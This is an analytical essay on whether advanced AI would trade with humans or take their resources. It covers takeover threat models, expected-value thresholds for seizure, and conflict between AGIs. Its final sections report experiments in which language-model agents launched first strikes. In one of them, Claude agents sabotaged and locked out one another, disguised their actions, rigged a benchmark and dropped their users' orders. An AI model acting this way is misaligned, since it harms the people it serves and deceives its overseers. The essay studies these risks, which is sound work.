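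In Armstrong's example, the human could end up earning far less energy from trade than a human body needs. As the AI's resources grow, it will eventually make some videos itself as well as hamburgers. A video then sells for what it costs the AI to make, which is four hamburgers or 20 joules. This is the best price the human can get, but the AI no longer gains anything from the trade, so it would lose nothing by ending it. At that price, a human who makes 100 videos a day earns the equivalent of 2,000 joules. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day, which is over 4,000 times as much.

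Those figures are invented, and the real gap may be far smaller or even be reversed for some work. Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one person's brainpower. The Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts, seven times what a human body uses. But an AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a person's job, and it may find a method that takes much less computing.

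People whose work no longer supports them could live on a share of the profits from AI, paid through taxes or ownership. That would solve the problem of low pay, as long as the stronger party pays the taxes or respects the ownership rights.

### When the partner's resources are worth more than its work

In Armstrong's example, the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the human spends on one. The AI would rather trade than do without the human's videos, but it would much rather have the human's energy, so Armstrong did not offer the example as reassurance.

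Armstrong added that if the human could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to take the human's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. The human's energy for the day is a million joules, enough for the AI to make 50,000 videos, so the attempt gains it one video on average and is worthwhile if the AI loses less than one video by failing. If failure also ends the day's trade at two hamburgers per video, the AI loses the 1,000 joules it would have saved, so it needs at least a one in 1,000 chance of success. Armstrong expected the AI to accept even worse odds if the future were longer. That is true if the penalty for failure stays fixed, but if failure ends trade forever, the penalty grows with the prize and the required chance stays at one in 1,000. Either way, deterring an AI that cares only about energy takes much more than the threat of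 losing a trading partner.

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made a related argument against the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined them surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture all its energy. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would lose them about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

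People could buy the sunlight only if they used it to make something that the superintelligences valued more than what the superintelligences could make with it. Yudkowsky thought this would be odd, given how much better the superintelligences would be at using energy. Comparative advantage doesn't help people here, because it compares trading with leaving each other alone, and the stronger party can also take the sunlight.

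The fraction's small size also gives grounds for hope, because an agent that cared about people even slightly might give up half a billionth of its income to keep them alive. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns agents that don't care at all, and those are the agents the efficiency argument is supposed to restrain.

An agent that values its partner's work might still prefer a different partner. Suppose A could build a new partner, D, that also has Y but is easier to deal with, cutting A's coordination cost from 15 to 5. Each project would then leave A with 125 instead of 115. If D cost 100 to build, A would recover that after ten projects. B would lose its partner but could still work alone and keep 70. If A needed B's land or machines to build D, B might lose those as well. Replacement is therefore much more dangerous for a weaker agent that holds something the stronger one wants.

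### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humanity often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing insects off crops and mending cracks in places human hands can't reach. Humans can't get this work by force, since all they can take from ants is some dirt and tiny amounts of food.

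She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and that they might work for $5. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5 kg animal in weeks. If that takes three weeks, the colony carries off about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. People charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning.

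According to Grace, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and they may be unable to remember a promise. An AI, however, could talk to people. Even a very simple message can be valuable. If ants understood that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

The comparison shows that a huge difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade. But the ants' prospects depend on having skills that would take people a lot of resources to replicate, so Grace's argument relies on the same condition as the rest of the debate. She acknowledges that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that people would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. But she adds that this might not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people could still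 have some niche uses for a while.

A partner with no useful skills can still offer to stop interfering. A participant in a later online discussion suggested that people would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in exchange for not being bitten, because wiping mosquitoes out would be so difficult. Another replied that an AI would have to spend resources on removing people only once, whereas leaving them alone would permanently deprive it of the space and energy they use. If leaving people alone takes 2 units of resources a year and removing them takes 50, an AI that plans more than 25 years ahead saves resources by removing them.

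A more capable agent needs fewer resources to remove people, but also fewer to find energy elsewhere or work around them, and nobody knows which requirement will fall faster. Moving aside is also a poor option for the weaker agent if the stronger one eventually wants the place it moved to.

### Three reasons to hold back

In Thompson's model, people produce something the AI wants, such as zinc. He considers three cases in which the AI is too strong for people to punish but may still not take everything.

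In the first case, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. An AI that takes everything gets a large amount once, but less afterwards because people flee. It can instead take a moderate share each round, which Thompson calls skimming. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later round, *T* what it gets per round by skimming, and δ the weight it gives to the next round. Skimming is at least as good when

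δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose the AI could either take 100 now and 20 in each later round, or skim 60 every round. It should skim if δ is at least 40/80 = 0.5. This requires that people can leave and take their production with them, that the AIs don't collude, and that some rival will take less. Thompson assumes one will, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent.

In the second case, people are trapped under a single AI. Taking everything still lowers the AI's future income, this time because people who lose all they make have little reason to make more. The same formula applies, and a patient AI takes a regular share, as a ruler collects taxes. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, since an impatient AI would take more.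 However, an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to be patient.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on *s* being low. Thompson assumes that people's output remains worth having because the AI has more valuable things to do than make zinc. But suppose it could take everything, fill the land with its own machines, and earn 70 a round from them. That is more than the 60 it gets by taxing people, so it should take everything however patient it is. A long future then makes things worse for people, because the AI collects the higher income for longer.

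In the third case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, which removes its long-term interest. People respond by making only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can take what little they have, ignore them, or pay them in advance to make more. Thompson based this on an economic model of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it should pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 60% as much as zinc delivered today. This requires that people can collectively stop producing, that the AI can't force them to work, and that it wants the zinc they would make more than the ground they live on.

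People get paid only in this last case. In the other two, Thompson's AI never trades, because he assumes that it gains more from any kind of taking. His model therefore gives a strong agent reasons to leave people something, which may prevent a catastrophe. But skimming and taxing are not cooperation under a plan meant to benefit both sides. Thompson says the same logic would cover slavery, and that the AI would keep its slaves healthy and educated if that made them produce more.

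### Being good to the weak as insurance

A different argument, made online in 2024, would give even an agent with no use for people a reason to treat them well. However strong an agent is, it may one day meet a stronger one, perhaps an AI built by a much older civilisation. It should therefore follow the rule that the strong treat the weak well, in the hope that stronger agents follow it too. Agents could all adopt the rule without having met, because each can work out that the others face the same danger.

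We can treat this as an insurance policy. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an agent gives up by sparing weaker ones, *m* the chance that it meets a stronger agent, and *d* the amount by which its past kindness improves its chance of surviving that meeting. If not surviving would cost it everything, the policy is worthwhile when

*m* × *d* > *c*

For Earth's sunlight, *c* is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If the chance of meeting a stronger agent is one in 1,000, past kindness needs to raise the chance of survival by only about one in two million.

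The policy looks attractive because it requires giving up so little, but *d* may be zero or negative. A stronger agent might not follow the rule, might be unable to check how a newcomer had behaved, or might protect only agents above a certain level of strength. The argument's author replied that an agent that set such a minimum would have to worry that a stronger one would set it higher. A stronger agent might also dislike newcomers that had protected its potential rivals. The probabilities are so small that nobody has good grounds for saying which effect is larger.

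The rule also works only if every agent believes a stronger one might exist. If the strongest agent knew it was the strongest, it would have no reason to follow the rule. The second-strongest would then expect no protection from it and would have no reason to follow the rule either, and so on down to the weakest. Cooperation unravels in the same way when agents know which round of a repeated game is the last. Uncertainty can prevent this, and the author argued that in a universe 13.8 billion years old, no new AI could be sure it was the strongest. A critic compared people who make this argument to gazelles warning a lion about dragons. The critic's objection was that the lion sees no dragons, and that lions that ignore the warning eat more gazelles and have more cubs.

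The critic's lions raise the question of whether less generous agents would outgrow generous ones. Suppose two civilisations expand through space. One takes everything it finds and grows by 10% per period, while the other spares weaker agents and grows by 9%. After 100 periods, the first is about 2.5 times as large, and it may win when they meet. But if the generous one gives up only the sunlight reaching one planet, it falls behind by less than a billionth. How much generosity slows growth therefore depends on how many weaker agents there are and how much each gets.

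In reply, the author suggested that the alliance could put growth first and keep weaker civilisations on small protected islands, which would take negligible resources. This would make the alliance more competitive but reduce what it offers the weak. The alliance would still have to find its members, check their conduct and settle their disputes, and the resources for this belong in *c*. The argument deserves some weight as an account of what a calculating agent might do under extreme uncertainty. But people can't rely on it much, because the AI would have to believe it before deciding what to do with them, and no one has ever observed a stronger agent.

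### When seizure pays

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI attacks depends on how much it expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to succeed than an all-powerful one, so it has less reason to try.

The running case shows how close that comparison can be. Suppose A can try to seize Y at a cost of 5, with a 95% chance of success. If it succeeds, it has both capacities and needs no partner, so its project leaves it with 150 − 20 = 130, before subtracting the cost of the attack. If it fails, it gets nothing. On average it ends up with

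0.95 × 130 − 5 = 118.5

This beats the 115 from cooperating, so an A that cares only about its own result should attack.

B is much worse off. Suppose B has nothing left if the attack succeeds, and works alone and keeps 70 if it fails. B then has 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 on average. A gains 3.5 by attacking, but the pair's total falls by 108, from 230 to 122. A theory that predicted cooperation whenever it maximised the total would be wrong here.

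A should attack only if its chance of success is above 120/130, or about 92%. This threshold moves a lot when the circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Chance of success above which A should attack |
|---|---|
| As described | 92% |
| B's defences raise the cost of attacking to 10 | 96% |
| After a failed attack, A can still work alone and keep 70 | 83% |
| B charges A a fee of 40 for cooperating | 62% |
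| A can use both capacities for a second project of its own | 46% |

A high fee makes both withholding and attacking more tempting, so the weaker agent has a reason to charge less than the stronger one could afford.

The last row, the most troubling, assumes that A can use the time and equipment that went into B's project for another project worth 150. A successful attack then leaves A with 260. At a 95% chance of success, A expects 242 and B still expects 3.5, for a total of 245.5, which is more than the 230 from cooperating. The attack makes B destitute but raises the pair's expected total, because A saves the cost of coordination and uses everything for its own ends. Armstrong's AI, which could make 500 videos with the energy a human spends on one, would raise total output even more. The weaker agent therefore cannot rely on efficiency for protection when the stronger one can put its resources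 to better use.

An attack is also more attractive if the capacity survives being seized. If Y is a machine that A can keep running, a successful attack gives A 130 in every later round. Suppose that A weights each round at 0.9 times the one before, and that a failed attack leaves it with nothing in the first round and 70 in each later one. The threshold then falls from 92% to 78%. Patience encourages an attack here because the gain lasts, whereas it discouraged agents from withholding a capacity because withholding brought only a one-time gain.

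If Y is instead a skill that disappears with B, A has to reproduce it from the next round on and falls back to 70. Even if the attack is certain to succeed, A gains only 10 once and loses 45 in each later round. Attacking therefore benefits A only if δ is below 0.18, the same threshold as for withholding. Skills, trust and the willingness to work are harder to seize than machines and land, as Grace's ants show, although skills may become easier to do without as copying takes fewer resources.

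American history offers a rough test of whether stronger parties fight more when they have less to lose by fighting. In a 1994 study, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney counted treaties and battles between Native Americans and white settlers. *Raid or Trade?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, says they found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and that warfare became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that battles outnumbered treaties in the three decades after 1840.

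One explanation is the standing army created during the war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards, the army did much of the fighting for them. This fits the calculation for A, which has more reason to attack when it loses less by fighting. The timing does not prove that the army caused the change, since the land, the tribes and the number of settlers also changed as the frontier moved. A tribe that expected to lose a war might also sign a very unfair treaty.

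## Ask whether the agents can avoid a costly fight

When A tries to seize Y in the running case, it gains 3.5 on average and the pair loses 108. Both agents have a reason to settle, because B could give A much more than 3.5 not to attack and still be better off than if A attacked. Whether they settle depends on what they know about each other and which promises they can keep.

### How much a fight uses up

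A spent only 5 on its attack, and B spent nothing extra to resist. In most conflicts both sides commit resources, and each commits more because the other does. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of such contests in 1980. In his model, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets back what they spent.

Suppose A and B fight over a prize of 100, with A spending *x* and B spending *y*. On average, A ends up with

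100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)². A should keep adding units until this gain falls to 1, and so should B. Because the agents are equal, they spend the same amount. Replacing *y* with *x* gives 100/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize, although a coin toss would have given each agent the same chance of winning without any spending.

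With *N* equal agents, total spending is 100 × (*N* − 1)/*N*. Three agents spend about 67 in total, ten spend 90 and a hundred spend 99. With ten agents, each spends 9 and wins 10 on average, for an average net gain of 1.

Spending may affect the outcome more or less strongly than this. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) uses a general version of the model, in which an agent that spends twice as much as a rival is 2^τ times as likely to win. The table shows the agents' total spending when the prize is worth 100.

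| How decisive spending is | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 25 | 45 |
| τ = 1 (the case above) | 50 | 90 |
| τ = 2 | 100 | 100 |

At τ = 0.5, half the prize's value is left over however many agents compete. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), the same thing happens when each extra unit of effort takes more resources than the last. Fights between unequal agents also waste less. If every unit A spends counts for four of B's, each agent spends 16 units instead of the 25 they would spend if they were evenly matched, and A wins 80% of the time.

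The model covers only what contestants spend, so a fight that also damages the prize wastes more than the model predicts. Real contests can also waste less. Hillman and Long (2017) report in *Rent Seeking* that Tullock saw less spending than the size of the prizes had led him to expect. One reason he gave was that many contestants are groups seeking a benefit for all their members, so each member can leave the spending to the others.

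The first table of arrangements left out a figure for competition, but we can calculate one with the contest model. If A and B cooperated but then fought over who keeps the joint surplus of 90, they would use up 45 of it in the fight.

### A settlement both sides prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both know beforehand that fighting will be costly. Suppose two states must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to war.

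More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the losses A and B would each suffer from a war, win or lose, as shares of the prize. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *b*. The gap between these limits is *a* + *b*, the total loss from the war, so a more wasteful war leaves a wider range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

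In the seizure example, a fight leaves A with 118.5 on average and B with 3.5, or 122 in total, while cooperation leaves the pair with 230. If B gives A anything between 3.5 and 111.5 to cooperate, both do better than they would by fighting. The width of that range, 108, is the amount the fight would waste.

Such a settlement can still be very bad for the weaker side. A payment of 111 leaves B with 4, barely more than it could expect if attacked. If A could use both capacities for a second project of its own, the pair would expect 245.5 from a fight, more than the 230 from cooperating, so no payment under the old plan would satisfy both. But B could hand over Y. A would then have 260 without a fight and could pay B between 3.5 and 18 for it. Both would prefer this to fighting, although B would be giving up its livelihood.

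### Why the agents may miss it

Fearon's argument shows that a deal exists, but two rational states may still be unable to find it or keep it.

Agents may fight because one has information the other lacks. Suppose A can take part of a disputed 100 units of resources, and B must accept the rest or fight for all 100. Each has an even chance of winning. Fighting would use up 20 units of A's resources and either 10 or 40 of B's, and only B knows which. If A takes 60, B will accept either way, because fighting would leave it with at most 50 − 10 = 40 on average. If A takes 90, B will accept if fighting would use up 40 of its units, but will fight if it would use up only 10, leaving A with 30 on average. Taking 90 is better for A if it thinks B's higher figure is more likely than not. If A is 60% sure of this, it will accept a 40% risk of war.

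B can't solve the problem by telling A how much B would lose by fighting. B would say 10 in either case, since being believed would leave it with 40 instead of 10, so A learns nothing from the answer. To convince A, B has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such actions can themselves make war more likely. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and gave the warning little weight.

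States may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about Japanese strength, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined the plan. Fearon was cautious about this kind of explanation. If hidden strength often mattered, we should see leaders become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case of this.

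A different problem arises when one side is growing stronger, because it may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its future strength. Suppose A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide in every round, and value each round at 0.9 times the one before, so all the rounds together are worth 1,000. A war uses up 100 units from each side, and the winner takes everything from then on. They are equally strong now, but from the next round A would win 90% of the time.

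If B fights now, it expects 500 − 100 = 400. If it waits, a later war would be worth only 100 − 100 = 0 to it, so A could then offer it almost nothing. Even if A gives up the entire first 100, B gets only 100 from peace, compared with 400 from war. Both would prefer a permanent even split, worth 500 each, but A cannot commit to one. B therefore attacks to avoid the poor peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before another succeeds.

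Conceding computing, land or anything else that makes the recipient stronger can cause the same trouble. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands that it seems to have considered vital to the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed.

A large advantage to striking first is also dangerous. If the attacker in the $100 example wins 75% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to whichever side launches it, and no split of $100 gives both sides that much. Threatening to retaliate in later rounds doesn't help if the victim may not survive the first round.

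The agents may also be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so it faces the same problem of promises. The lecture outline *The Causes of War* adds another cause, which is that keeping the peace also takes resources. If guarding against a rival takes 10 units every round and defeating it takes 60 once, fighting uses fewer resources after six rounds.

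### When artificial general intelligences might fight

These causes could also produce conflict among AGIs. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine this possibility in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Special efforts to prevent such conflict would be unnecessary if AGIs avoided it anyway. Clifton et al. therefore ask whether conflict is costly by the AGIs' own standards, meaning that there is another outcome all of them would prefer, and whether an AGI that is able to fight is necessarily able to avoid fighting.

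In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton answers no to the second question. Setting aside some implausible cases, he traces costly fights between rational agents to private information, promises that others can't trust, and miscoordination. Miscoordination can happen even when the agents know each other's strength and can keep any promise they make. Suppose A and B each commit in advance to demanding either 30 or 60 of their joint surplus of 90. Demanding 60 is better for A if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to do the same. If B reasons the same way, they demand 120 in total, and neither can back down.

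AGIs may have ways of building trust that people lack. One AGI could let another inspect a copy of itself, or the two could build a successor that carries out their agreement, much like the merging of goals described earlier. Clifton gives three reasons why these methods might not be enough.

Agents might fail to avoid a fight for three reasons. First, they may face competitive pressure while AGIs are still developing. An agent may need a lot of time to redesign itself so that others can verify its intentions, and rivals that spend that time growing may overtake it. Second, an early system might be able to start a destructive conflict long before it can examine a rival's workings or build a trustworthy successor. The third reason would apply even to very advanced agents. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may be so hard to summarise that others could discover it only by running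 simulations that need a lot of computing power, and they might still be unable to tell whether the information they had received was true.

Making agents slightly better at keeping promises could make matters worse, because an agent that can commit to peace can also commit to a threat. If others are more likely to believe its threats, it may make more of them, and it will sometimes have to carry one out. Clifton mentions proposals for limiting the damage. Agents could agree in advance on a fallback procedure to use if their demands clash. Designers could also give an AI a *surrogate goal*, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, just as it would to a threat against what its owner values. An opponent could then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody would be hurt if it were carried out.

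The first question is whether conflict leaves the AGIs themselves worse off, which depends on what they want. An agent might want only to frustrate another agent's goals, or it might prefer endless punishment to any settlement but its favourite. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder versions also make peace harder. Suppose both sides in Fearon's example count each dollar the other has as a loss of 50 cents to themselves. The range of shares that both prefer to war then shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If they count it as a loss of a full dollar, no division is better than war for both.

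AI systems could acquire spite in training. If developers select the agent that scores highest relative to its opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own points to make its opponents lose more. Developers can avoid this by rewarding agents for their own results.

### The case for expecting few fights

Optimists expect advanced AI systems to be as good at cooperating as at everything else. Better prediction should help them deal with private information. In an online discussion about how AIs might coordinate, one participant suggested that agents fight only if they don't both know who would win, since otherwise they could agree on the result without fighting.

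Another participant replied that knowing the odds is not enough to avoid a war. Suppose A would conquer B with 90% probability and a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless it lands on 1. But A could attack anyway if it lost the roll, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%. B should therefore refuse unless something forces A to honour the result. Someone else doubted that prediction would improve at all, because agents that get better at detecting lies may also get better at telling them.

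Clifton describes how two agents that can also make binding promises could replace a war with a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning. Each agent would reveal its strength and secret weapons only if the other had committed not to use the information against it. He and DiGiovanni found that agents able to do this always have an efficient equilibrium available, though they might still end up in a worse one, as A and B can.

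Outsiders can partly enforce promises that aren't binding on their own. *Defect or Cooperate*, a post about AIs that share the world's computers, describes ten AIs with a tenth of the computing each. One could try to grab everything, but would lose what it has if the others stopped it. If the others defeat such attempts 99% of the time, a grab is worth 1% of the total on average. Cooperating is worth 9.9%, slightly less than the AI's 10% share, because another AI may try a grab and win. If the others succeed only 90% of the time, a grab is worth 10% and cooperating 9%. Cooperating is therefore worth more only if the others succeed at least about 91% of the time. With a hundred AIs holding 1% each, that threshold rises to about 99%, because each has less to lose. A commenter pointed out that nobody had explained how the group would disable a rogue AI in practice.

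The optimistic case is more convincing for mature agents that have had time to build these tools than for the first agents that can do serious damage. Even if talks between A and B ended in a fight only one time in ten, their average total would fall from 230 to about 219.

### Attack or hold back

Existing models do not reliably avoid a first strike. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), copies of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 games in which each agent could attack or do nothing. An agent did best if it alone attacked, second best if neither did, third best if both did, and worst if only the other did. Any attack ended the game. A peaceful game stopped after ten rounds, but the agents were told this in only one version.

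| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Games in which every agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 34% |
| Two agents, with public messages | 42.5% | 9% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 41% |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 65% |

The last column comes closest to costly conflict in Clifton's sense, because every agent ranked that outcome below peace. When only one of two agents attacked, the attacker got the outcome it liked best. Messages therefore did most to prevent the fights that both sides would have wanted to avoid, although the messages weren't binding. One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack announce it a round in advance.

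Across the four versions, 96% of GPT-5 games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet games. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games when it didn't know when the game would end, but all its games ended in an attack when it knew there were ten rounds, as expected from the earlier argument about a known final round.

This game is a harsh test of whether agents can settle a dispute. The agents had nothing to divide, couldn't pay each other, and faced no retaliation after an attack, because attacking ended the game. Nearly all the wars in the basic version began in the first round, before either agent had seen the other act.

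### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested what happens when agents can talk, back down or compromise. Prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use, it gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one computer running a Python program and told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language. The copies had four hours and did not know about each other at first. The program could end up in only one of the three languages, so they were competing for something they could not easily divide.

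With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, disguised what they were doing and sometimes locked the others out of the system. The hostility started as a mistake, because each agent was only following its orders. In the more successful runs, the agents realised this, undid the damage, apologised and agreed on a truce, often asking a human to step in.

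Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and recorded whether each episode ended by force, by all but one agent giving up, by truce or not at all. Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but dozens of conflicts between agents running the two older models stayed unresolved.

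The 98% measures how the conflicts ended, and many did not start peacefully. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force faster. If a lockout did permanent harm, a later truce would help much less. The agents were also copies of one model, so they may have understood and trusted each other more easily than they would agents from another company. None of them had anything of its own to lose by conceding, and an agent that wanted the program for itself might have refused to concede.

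In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program ran in each language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, much as a state might exaggerate its strength in negotiations. It won, and the losers accepted the result although nothing forced them to.

The losing agents abandoned their users' instructions when they conceded. The truce used few of the agents' resources, but two of the three orders went unfulfilled because of a contest the agents had set up themselves. Agents that stop and ask a human can also count as reaching a truce, and they leave the choice of language to the people who gave the orders.
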